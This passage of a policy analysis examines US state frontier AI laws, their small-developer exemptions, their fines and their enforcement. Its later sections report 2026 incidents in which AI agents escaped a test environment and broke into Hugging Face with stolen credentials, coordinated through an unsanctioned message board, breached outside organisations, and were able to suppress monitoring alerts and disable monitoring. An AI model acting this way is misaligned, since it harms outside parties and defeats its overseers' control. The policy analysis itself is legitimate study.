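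California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover a business if it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small company that handles a lot of data is therefore covered. An equivalent frontier law would put the full duties on any developer with either high revenue or very large training runs, which SB 53 does not do.

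Colorado's experience cannot show how a small-business exemption affects firms, because the 2024 act never took effect. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order in the xAI case bars the attorney general from enforcing it for now. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction. If the rules are adopted on 19 November, xAI has until 17 December. If it asks for an injunction, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules.

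## The case against sparing small firms: danger does not follow revenue

The economic defence of the exemptions rests on an assumption that is weak for frontier models, that a small developer can do less harm than a large one. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can do so whether its developer sold $5 billion of subscriptions last year or none. Neil Chilson, who wants less regulation for companies of every size, argued in Out of Control that legislators who justify a law by what models can do have no good reason to consider developers' revenue.

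The California Legislature partly conceded that danger does not follow revenue when it found in SB 53 that future models from "smaller companies or that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk". That finding covers small companies training at the frontier and any company, whatever its revenue, whose models trail the leaders. The revenue test gives the small companies lighter duties. Trailing models often escape the law because they fall under its compute threshold, and repealing the revenue test would not change that.

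### The judgment-proof problem

Small companies may also have less reason to be careful, because a company can't lose more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell observed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), which would cause harm *h*. Society does best when the company minimises

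*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If its assets *y* are smaller than the harm *h*, it will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* rather than *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is its spending on care and *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm. It spends too little on care because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for.

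Suppose a start-up has raised $200 million. It has spent $83 million on computing for one training run at the compute threshold and most of the rest on staff, and it has $50 million in assets left. Its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. Spending $4 million on more testing and stronger safeguards would cut that chance to 0.2 percent.

| | Without care | With care | Saving from care |
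| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to everyone | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Start-up's expected damages under strict liability | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| Start-up's expected damages under negligence | $0.5 million | Nothing | $0.5 million |

Society gains $8 million from care that costs $4 million. The start-up saves at most $500,000 by taking that care, so it will skip it if it considers only money.

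Taking care saves a company more under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence even if an accident happens. Shavell showed that this makes the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence, though it doesn't remove it. In the example, a company would need assets of $400 million under negligence, or $500 million under strict liability, before care paid for itself. The second figure matches the $500 million revenue test only by coincidence, since both figures would halve if care cost $2 million.

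The start-up also has too little reason to ask whether it should train the model at all. Suppose the project would earn it $3 million after every cost except accidents. It would go ahead because it expects to pay only $500,000 in damages, although the project imposes $10 million of expected harm on others. Even with proper care, the project would cost society more than it earned. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions.

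Two features of real start-ups soften the result. First, an accident would have taken the money spent on care anyway. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that this could in theory even lead a poor injurer to take too much care, but in the example the effect is worth only $8,000. The second feature, the company's market value, matters far more. If investors think the start-up is worth $2 billion and a disaster would wipe that out, its owners have $2 billion at stake instead of $50 million, and care saves them about $16 million. A start-up with a soaring valuation therefore has good reason to be careful. One that is running out of cash and losing investors' interest has much less reason, and it may be tempted to release a model early to stay alive.

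The judgment-proof problem depends on assets and market value, and the revenue test measures neither. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank and no customers counts as small, but it could pay a $1 billion judgment and so would take adequate precautions. A company with $600 million in revenue and heavy debts counts as large, but it might be unable to pay and might not take them.

### What fining small developers would change

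Small frontier developers face no fine under the main penalty clauses. If California extended its $1 million maximum fine to them, they would probably file their paperwork, because a short transparency report or incident report costs very little to write and even a 50 percent chance of the full fine is an expected loss of $500,000. The fine would also avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it would fall due before anyone is hurt and would be small next to the start-up's assets.

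The start-up would still not spend the $4 million on care, because the fine for non-disclosure applies to a missing document, not an unsafe model. It could publish its seven facts accurately, test nothing, and pay no fine. Requiring it to write a frontier AI framework would help a little more, since it could then be fined for breaking its own promises. But it could promise very little, and a $1 million fine is less than the $4 million needed to keep a larger promise.

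To change the start-up's decision, the state would have to fine the lack of care itself. If regulators caught half of all offenders, the fine would need to exceed about $7 million, which the start-up could pay. Shavell listed this kind of direct safety regulation as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, but warned that its value depends on how well regulators can design the rules. The state acts largely avoid that difficulty by letting large developers write their own rules.

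SB 1047 had bigger fines, up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For an $83 million training run, those caps are $8.3 million and about $25 million. The fines would have deterred less than their size suggests, because they applied mainly when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. After a $1 billion accident, the victims' claims would already exceed everything the start-up owned, so the prospect of another $8.3 million fine would not deter it.

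Disclosure has some value that this calculation leaves out. A report of one company's near miss can warn other developers, and published safety practices let investors and customers avoid a careless firm. Better records also help victims prove negligence, but the example already assumes that victims win every time, and taking care still costs the firm more than it saves.

### Moving dangerous work to small firms

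If small companies have less to lose, a large company can profit by handing them its dangerous work. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990). They looked at hazards such as toxic materials in the workplace, which make workers ill long after exposure and lead to large damages. The delay gives companies time to arrange for whoever did the dangerous work to have no money when the claims come in.

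Ringleb and Wiggins tested the idea on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such injuries grew. Greater exposure to liability was associated with more small firms entering hazardous industries. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found a similar pattern for hazardous materials at work. Firms exposed to liability were less likely to keep every stage of production in-house, and small firms' production rose. Ringleb worked on both studies, so they are not entirely independent.

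A rise in the number of small firms doesn't by itself show that companies are dodging liability. In Hamilton's (1998) model, from *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, every firm can pay its damages in full, so none has a reason to hide behind a small company. New firms can still enter when liability rises. If each extra unit of output adds more injuries than the last, each existing firm does better to produce less, and newcomers supply the rest. Safety in the model is still optimal.

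*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Alberini and Austin, compares toxic spills in American states that made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste with spills in states that did not. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but its effect varied with firm size. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number did not necessarily grow.

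The evidence is stronger for companies that keep dangerous work in a subsidiary. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied the effects of a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up after their subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they invested less in pollution control and not because they produced more. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes another study, in which one extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39 percent increase in toxic emissions. That is only a correlation, and companies with dirty plants may prefer complicated structures for other reasons.

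The affiliate rule stops a technology group from escaping the framework duty by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But the rule covers only duties and fines under the acts, so it does not make the parent pay damages. The group could still keep its models in a subsidiary with $50 million in assets, write a framework, and leave victims to collect from the subsidiary. Courts can make a parent pay, but American courts seldom do.

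An independent start-up has no affiliates to count, but the price of training gives some protection. A small firm could take over a hazardous job in a 1970s factory with a few workers and a truck, while a training run at the compute threshold costs about $83 million in computing alone. An investor who puts up that money will usually want a say in the result, and if the investor takes control, the affiliate rule applies. A large company could still take a minority stake and sign a licence, and Brookings reports that some observers worry companies may arrange their operations to avoid the revenue test. No large developer is publicly known to have moved its frontier training to an exempt firm. Large developers have an obvious reason not to, since the model is usually their most valuable asset.

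Jobs that are cheaper than training are easier to outsource, and none of the three acts clearly counts them as frontier development. A large company can hire a small contractor to fine-tune a licensed model with fewer safeguards, or to run autonomous agents inside a customer's network. That work needs little capital and the contractor is judgment-proof, so outsourcing it fits the pattern Ringleb and Wiggins described much better than outsourcing training does. Published weights also resemble the slow-acting hazards they described. A start-up could release a model in 2027 and no longer exist when somebody misuses it in 2031.

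### How much danger sits below the revenue test

The clearest case is a laboratory with a lot of money and no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. That would pay for the computing for about 36 training runs at the compute threshold, at $83 million each. The company had not published the size of its training runs, so outsiders could not tell whether it was a frontier developer.

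If such a laboratory crosses the threshold, it has few obligations as long as it uses its models only internally, because only large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers can lose control of a model before releasing it, so the exemption is hard to defend for a rich company that does all its work in private.

Very few such companies seem to exist, since only two frontier developers were publicly known in January 2026 and both were probably large. An undisclosed run or two could mean there are more small ones, and their number should grow. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 to argue that the laws will soon cover too much. The projection also suggests that more developers will enter the tier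 with light duties and no fines, although far fewer than 200 developers could produce 200 models.

Distilled models are a larger gap, but the revenue test has little to do with it. Maldonado writes that, besides distillation, developers can make a small model that keeps much of a large one's ability by storing its weights less precisely, removing the weights that matter least, or rebuilding a trained model into a more efficient form. All of these methods take a fraction of the original computing. She adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which the computing threshold doesn't count. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 similarly complained that its threshold could catch routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities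 through efficient training.

Open-weight models are the best-known example. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and reported that it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier. R1 was built on a model that used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives

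6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a thirtieth of the compute threshold. Later reinforcement learning added to the total but almost certainly left it far below the threshold. DeepSeek would have no obligations for R1 under any of the three acts, even if it earned $50 billion a year. Nobody can recall the model's published weights either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Test scores may understate the lag, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests, but even a one-year lag would be short.

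A narrow AI model can be dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers made a drug-design AI system seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including new molecules with a higher predicted lethality than known agents. The researchers worked at a small drug-discovery company. Making and releasing a chemical weapon is much harder than designing one on a computer, so the experiment doesn't show that a small company could easily have caused a catastrophe. But the system was far too narrow to be a foundation model, and no revenue test or compute threshold in these acts would have applied to it.

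On this evidence, the revenue test leaves little danger outside the law in December 2026, because it exempts perhaps a handful of laboratories, or none. The compute threshold excludes much more, and the committee's staff expected the problem to grow, because more efficient training may reduce the computing needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm.

### Do the largest developers get there first?

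Defenders of the exemptions can reply that the most dangerous abilities appear first in the models of the largest developers. Training at the frontier is expensive, and the companies that can afford it mostly have high revenue. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, the large developer has to assess the risk, and everyone else gets some time to patch their systems before smaller firms catch up. Regulating six companies closely may therefore improve safety more than regulating sixty loosely.

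This is a good argument for starting with large developers. Its main weakness is that high revenue and technical leadership don't always go together. Anthropic very probably had less than $500 million in revenue in 2023, yet in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests. A $500 million revenue test in force that year would have treated one of the leading laboratories as small.

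The argument also assumes that someone will act before open-weight developers catch up. Suppose that in October 2027 a large developer finds that its newest model gives real help with biological weapons. A California legislator could introduce a bill early in 2028, the governor might sign it that September, and it would normally take effect on 1 January 2029, fifteen months after the discovery. A two-thirds vote could bring it into force sooner. Open-weight developers who were three or even twelve months behind would catch up before an ordinary bill took effect. The large developer's safeguards would not help, because its framework covers only its own models.

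Some defences built during the lead work against every model, including vaccines, software patches and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A leading laboratory can also make distillation harder by limiting what outsiders can extract from its system. How much harm the exemption does therefore depends partly on whether governments and companies build such defences in the months the lead gives them.

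### Other ways to decide who is covered

According to the committee's analysis, the California Department of Technology may recommend that SB 53's definitions use criteria based on what models can do, rather than only computing and revenue. The three alternatives that come up most often would each leave a different gap.

| Trigger | Would catch | Would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue above $500 million, with the compute threshold | Established companies that train frontier models | Rich laboratories without sales, and every model below the threshold |
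| Research spending | Rich laboratories without sales | Start-ups that train one or two models, and cheap followers |
| Measured capabilities | Distilled and open-weight models, whoever makes them | Models that nobody has tested properly |
| Compulsory insurance for frontier models | Small developers with too little to lose | Models below the threshold, and harm beyond the policy limit |

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for using research spending to decide which companies the law covers. They wanted the law to regulate companies rather than individual models, because the amount of computing used in training is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, and many risks come from how a company behaves, such as how it protects its models' weights or uses unreleased models. Spending on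 AI research tracks the size of a company's effort more closely than sales do. With a threshold of $1 billion a year, roughly the figure Anthropic had proposed, a laboratory that spent $1.2 billion on research and sold nothing would have the full duties.

Under a spending test, a start-up with $50 million left would stay exempt, as would most companies that distill other firms' models. Spending is also harder for outsiders to check than revenue, especially when a cloud company pays for its stake in a developer with computing time. A test based only on spending might cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software but trains nothing like a frontier model. Keeping the compute threshold as well would exclude the carmaker, but the law would again miss every model below the threshold.

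Measured capabilities are closest to what legislators worry about. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The European Union already considers capabilities in part. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 operations can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that European officials can also designate models that use less compute, case by case, based on their capabilities. The committee's analysis adds that officials may look at benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to models that the numerical criteria do not identify.

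If a law covers models based on their capabilities, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A developer that tests nothing can honestly say that it knows of no dangerous capability. Making every AI company run biological-weapons tests would be absurd, so a simple filter has to decide which models get tested, and it will miss any dangerous model below its threshold. A start-up would also find it hard to tell in advance whether its next model will be covered, a problem that SB 53 tells the department to consider. Defining covered models by comparison with the leaders doesn't work well either, because a model that can help to make a nerve agent doesn't become safer when three better models come out the following month. A test meant to catch developers behind the leaders has to use a fixed level of danger.

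Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover for any frontier model. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, an insurer that could see how careful the start-up was would charge $10 million without the extra care and $2 million with it. The extra care would save the start-up $8 million in premiums, so it would spend the $4 million that the care costs. It would need only enough cash for the premium, which its investors could supply if the project were worthwhile.

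If the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it charges both the same and the start-up skips the care. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can then make companies less careful than they would be without it, because the insurer pays for the harm and the premium leaves the company with less of its own money to lose. In the example, a $10 million premium cuts the start-up's stake from $50 million to $40 million. Requiring a minimum level of assets might work better, although it would shut out some poor companies with worthwhile projects. The best minimum would be lower than the full harm, since a company with $500 million at stake already takes the care in this example.

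Laws that require companies to carry insurance usually let them count their own assets towards the requirement. A laboratory with $3 billion could then go without a policy and still have reason to be careful, because its own money would be at risk, while a start-up would have to find an insurer. It is doubtful for now that insurers could judge the start-up's safety work. They have no record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to set a price, and they would rely on the same immature tests as a capability rule. Independent audits would give them some evidence, but Illinois will require these only of large developers. Insurance also pays only up to the policy limit. If a model helped to start a pandemic that cost $500 billion, a $1 billion policy would cover 0.2 percent of the harm.

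## How far fines deter the large developers that remain covered

The revenue test leaves perhaps five to eight companies subject to the main fines in the three acts. Unlike a start-up with $50 million left, these companies could easily pay any fine the acts allow. It is much less clear that the fines are large or likely enough to change what they do.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people who break rules weigh costs and benefits as they do in any other decision. If breaking a rule saves *S*, the fine is *F* and the chance of having to pay it is *p*, a company that cares only about money will obey when

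*pF* > *S*, which means *F* > *S* / *p*.

If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times what the violation saves.

Becker also showed that if a fine equals the harm divided by the chance of paying it, an offender's expected payment equals the harm. If a violation does $5 million of harm and the state punishes one in five such violations, the fine would be $25 million. Becker favoured high fines over frequent inspections because investigators cost money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another.

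The state acts cap the fine, which limits how much inspections can deter violations. Even if a state caught every offender, a single $1 million fine could not deter a violation that saves the developer more than $1 million.

A small fine may deter less than no fine. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. A lawsuit by a state carries far more stigma than a surcharge on a day-care bill, so the study is only weak evidence about AI companies.

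### The maximum fines

The table lists the maximum fines in the three acts and their earlier versions. The last column compares the maximum fine for a first violation with a training run's computing cost of $1 billion.

| Law | First violation | Later violations | First maximum on a $1 billion run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10% of the model's computing cost | 30% | $100 million (10%) |
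| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million (1%) |
| California SB 53, before September 2025 | $10 million at most | $10 million at most | $10 million at most (1%) |
| California SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million (0.1%) |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million (0.1%) |

Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release, and releasing a model two weeks early would bring in an extra $20 million in profit. A $1 million fine would not deter the early release even if it were certain, because it is only a twentieth of the gain. The 2025 RAISE Act's $10 million fine for a first violation would also be too small, but its $30 million fine for a second would deter if the chance of paying it were above two in three. SB 1047's maximum fine of $100 million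 would have matched the gain at a one-in-five chance, but skipping a test would seldom have led to that fine unless there was harm or an imminent threat.

Once all their duties are in force in 2028, the three states can each fine a developer for the same conduct. Their combined fines could reach at most $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat, still well short of $20 million.

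Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cites unnamed sources for that figure, which is a run rate and may be wrong. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $1 million every seven and a half minutes, or every fifteen minutes if its revenue were half that. A single $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the percentage falls as revenue grows.

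Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, and a 3.4 percent chance of paying that would outweigh a $20 million gain from breaking the law. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can set fines well below the maximum, so the comparison is between legal limits rather than likely fines.

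The state acts set maximum fines per violation but don't say how to count violations. If a developer failed to report 80 critical safety incidents and each counted as a separate violation, California could seek up to $80 million. New York could seek up to $238 million, because its maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. If a developer went 300 days without publishing a framework, a state might count one violation or 300. One violation seems the more natural reading, because New York set a daily fine for unfiled disclosure statements and could have done the same for frameworks.

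### What the states can fine

Under the main penalty clauses, states can fine developers for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failing to follow their own frameworks, and Illinois can also fine them for missed audits. The clauses do not cover causing harm through negligence. If a developer published a thin framework, followed it and reported every incident on time, no state could fine it under these clauses even if its carelessness contributed to 60 deaths. The victims' families could still sue.

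The fines are well suited to enforcing paperwork requirements, which cost little to meet. If an incident report takes $10,000 of staff time, even a 2 percent chance of a $1 million fine makes filing cheaper than not filing. Confidentiality also helps, because a developer can report an embarrassing failure without automatically losing customers, and so has less to gain from hiding it.

Only the fine for breaking a developer's own framework concerns how it handles its models, and this fine is easy to overlook. National Law Review's compliance guide, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), lists the other three grounds for a fine but omits this one. How strongly the fine deters a developer depends on what the developer has promised. A company that promises outside testing before every release risks a fine whenever it skips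 a test, while one that promises to "consider" testing faces almost no risk.

A developer can also weaken its framework, and must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can object to the change, but publication does not stop it. New York's wording may allow less vagueness than California's. The New York State Senate's bill text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required topic, while California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's attorney general could therefore argue more easily that a vague framework does not comply.

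Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, so outsiders cannot always tell whether a company kept its promises. But developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so state investigators can still ask for it.

The best defence of SB 53's small fines is that California's lawmakers designed the act to force disclosure and left other laws to punish harm. The committee's analysis calls it "very light-touch" and cites the governor's expert group, which compared AI to tobacco, an industry that hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. If companies have to publish what they know, customers, courts and legislators can act on it. A $1 million fine is enough to deter a company from hiding facts worth less than $1 million to it, but the tobacco companies' secrets were worth far more.

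### Whether the 2026 break-ins were reportable

The first real test of the definition of a critical safety incident came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

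Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the tests as misconfigured and adds that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

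Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of these events, and no public estimate puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. Stolen data could in principle count towards that total, because New York's definition of property includes intangible property. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, only a model's deception of its developer could still apply.

| Event | Evidence that the model deceived its developer | Reportable under the acts' definition? |
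| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Some, because agents communicated through an unapproved channel | Probably not, but there is a serious argument |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | None evident, since the tests were misconfigured | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI agents interact with federal websites | None evident | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI's internal agents able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Strong if an agent actually did it covertly | The likeliest of the four |

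The Hugging Face case depends on three phrases in the definition. Breaking out of a test environment gets around a control, but it is not necessarily a "deceptive technique", which suggests hiding or lying. The definition excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking ability, and such a test is not obviously meant to make a model deceive its developer. The state would also have to show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI has made that easier to argue by calling the attack a "warning shot" for the world, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes.

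Most people who have commented publicly think the law missed the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, regards the omission as a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to amend the act, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, and proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's three break-ins. OpenAI's published proposal does not mention larger fines.

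The gap comes from specific drafting choices. According to the committee's analysis, the September 2025 changes meant to answer opponents included limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". New York's 2025 text was broader, requiring developers to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions, so the only real dispute under that text would have been about the evidence of risk.

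Models constantly misbehave in small ways, and without narrow definitions, a state office could receive so many reports of blocked commands that it would struggle to notice the serious incidents. Computer-crime and data-breach laws also already apply to break-ins. But an agent that steals credentials and enters a stranger's servers is far from routine, and OpenAI's proposal suggests that a definition can cover such events without covering trivial ones.

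Even a clear duty to report the Hugging Face attack would not have led to a fine for the attack itself. A developer that reports an incident within the deadline owes no fine for it, however careless the developer was. OpenAI announced the attack publicly, though it wasn't clearly required to report it. A broader definition of a reportable incident would have mattered more for incidents that companies didn't announce.

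The narrow definition of catastrophic risk also limits the other violations, because it determines what a framework must address and which false statements about safety an attorney general can punish. The July attack is still relevant, because the listed conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks, so a framework has to address the risk of a very large one. If OpenAI's framework promised secure test environments and the company did not provide them, California could seek a fine for breaking that promise even if nobody had to report the attack.

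### Enforcement to December 2026

As of December 2026, no state was publicly known to have collected a fine under any of the three acts. Only SB 53 was in force, and it was less than a year old. Because incident reports are confidential, the public doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one about the break-ins. California's emergency services office must send the legislature its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, but the summary may not show whether either company did, because so few companies are covered.

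The clearest public accusation under the act came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If that is right, California could argue that OpenAI broke its own framework and published an incomplete transparency report. Fines for the two violations would total at most $2 million. The attorney general is not obliged to act on a private group's accusation.

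California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on grounds that include public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

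Bonta alleged that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and made deceptive public promises about safety. He also alleged that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

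The suit also shows how hard it is to learn what happened inside a laboratory. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A company that can delay an investigation for months is less likely to pay a fine, which lowers its expected penalty.

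The California attorney general's press release argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). This is close to the economic case for deterrence, that the company creating a risk should bear its cost. In his suit against OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta is seeking more than a fine under SB 53 could provide. He wants the court to order the company to change its business practices and give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

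The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). At that rate, 400 violations would total $1 million, and courts can count many violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

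The penalty will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it found 80 escapes and counted each as one violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them, the limit would be $2.5 billion, although judges must weigh the seriousness of the conduct and would probably award far less. A general consumer law from before the AI era may therefore expose a large developer to a larger penalty than the statute written for such companies, but nobody can say in advance how much larger.

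At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI under general law over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case. Florida's suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The frontier acts fine only the developer. A $1 million fine on the company doesn't give an executive the same reason to be careful as the risk of having to pay personally.

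Political pressure could reduce the chance of enforcement. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general might hesitate to threaten that income. Bonta did sue four months after the attack, but the company had already publicly admitted what happened. An attorney general would find it easier to ignore a violation that drew less public attention.

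### Audits, insiders and reputation

Illinois's yearly audit, which begins in 2028, should raise the chance that a state discovers a broken promise. Suppose states have a 5 percent chance of discovering a skipped test without an audit and a 60 percent chance with one. For a repeat violation that all three states fine at the maximum, the expected penalty would rise from $350,000 to $4.2 million. That would deter a company that saved $2 million by skipping the test, but not one that gained $20 million.

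The developer hires its own auditor, which can distort what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but it doesn't assign them.

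The fine for missing an audit may also be smaller than the audit's cost. If an audit cost $4 million, skipping it would be cheaper even with the maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. A large company would probably not defy a statute so openly, because doing so would invite a lawsuit and embarrass it in front of customers. Concern for its reputation would then be a stronger reason to get the audit than the fine.

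Employees can raise the chance of discovery without an audit. If 50 people know that a company skipped a promised test, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling the state, the chance that at least one will is about 39 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, and whistleblower protections matter because a company that frightens one employee into silence usually frightens others.

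Publicity seems to have influenced OpenAI more than any fine. After the July attack, it promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, and it asked for a tougher law. It did this before California sued, when nobody had threatened it with more than a small fine under SB 53. Concern for its reputation did less to prevent the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, although it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

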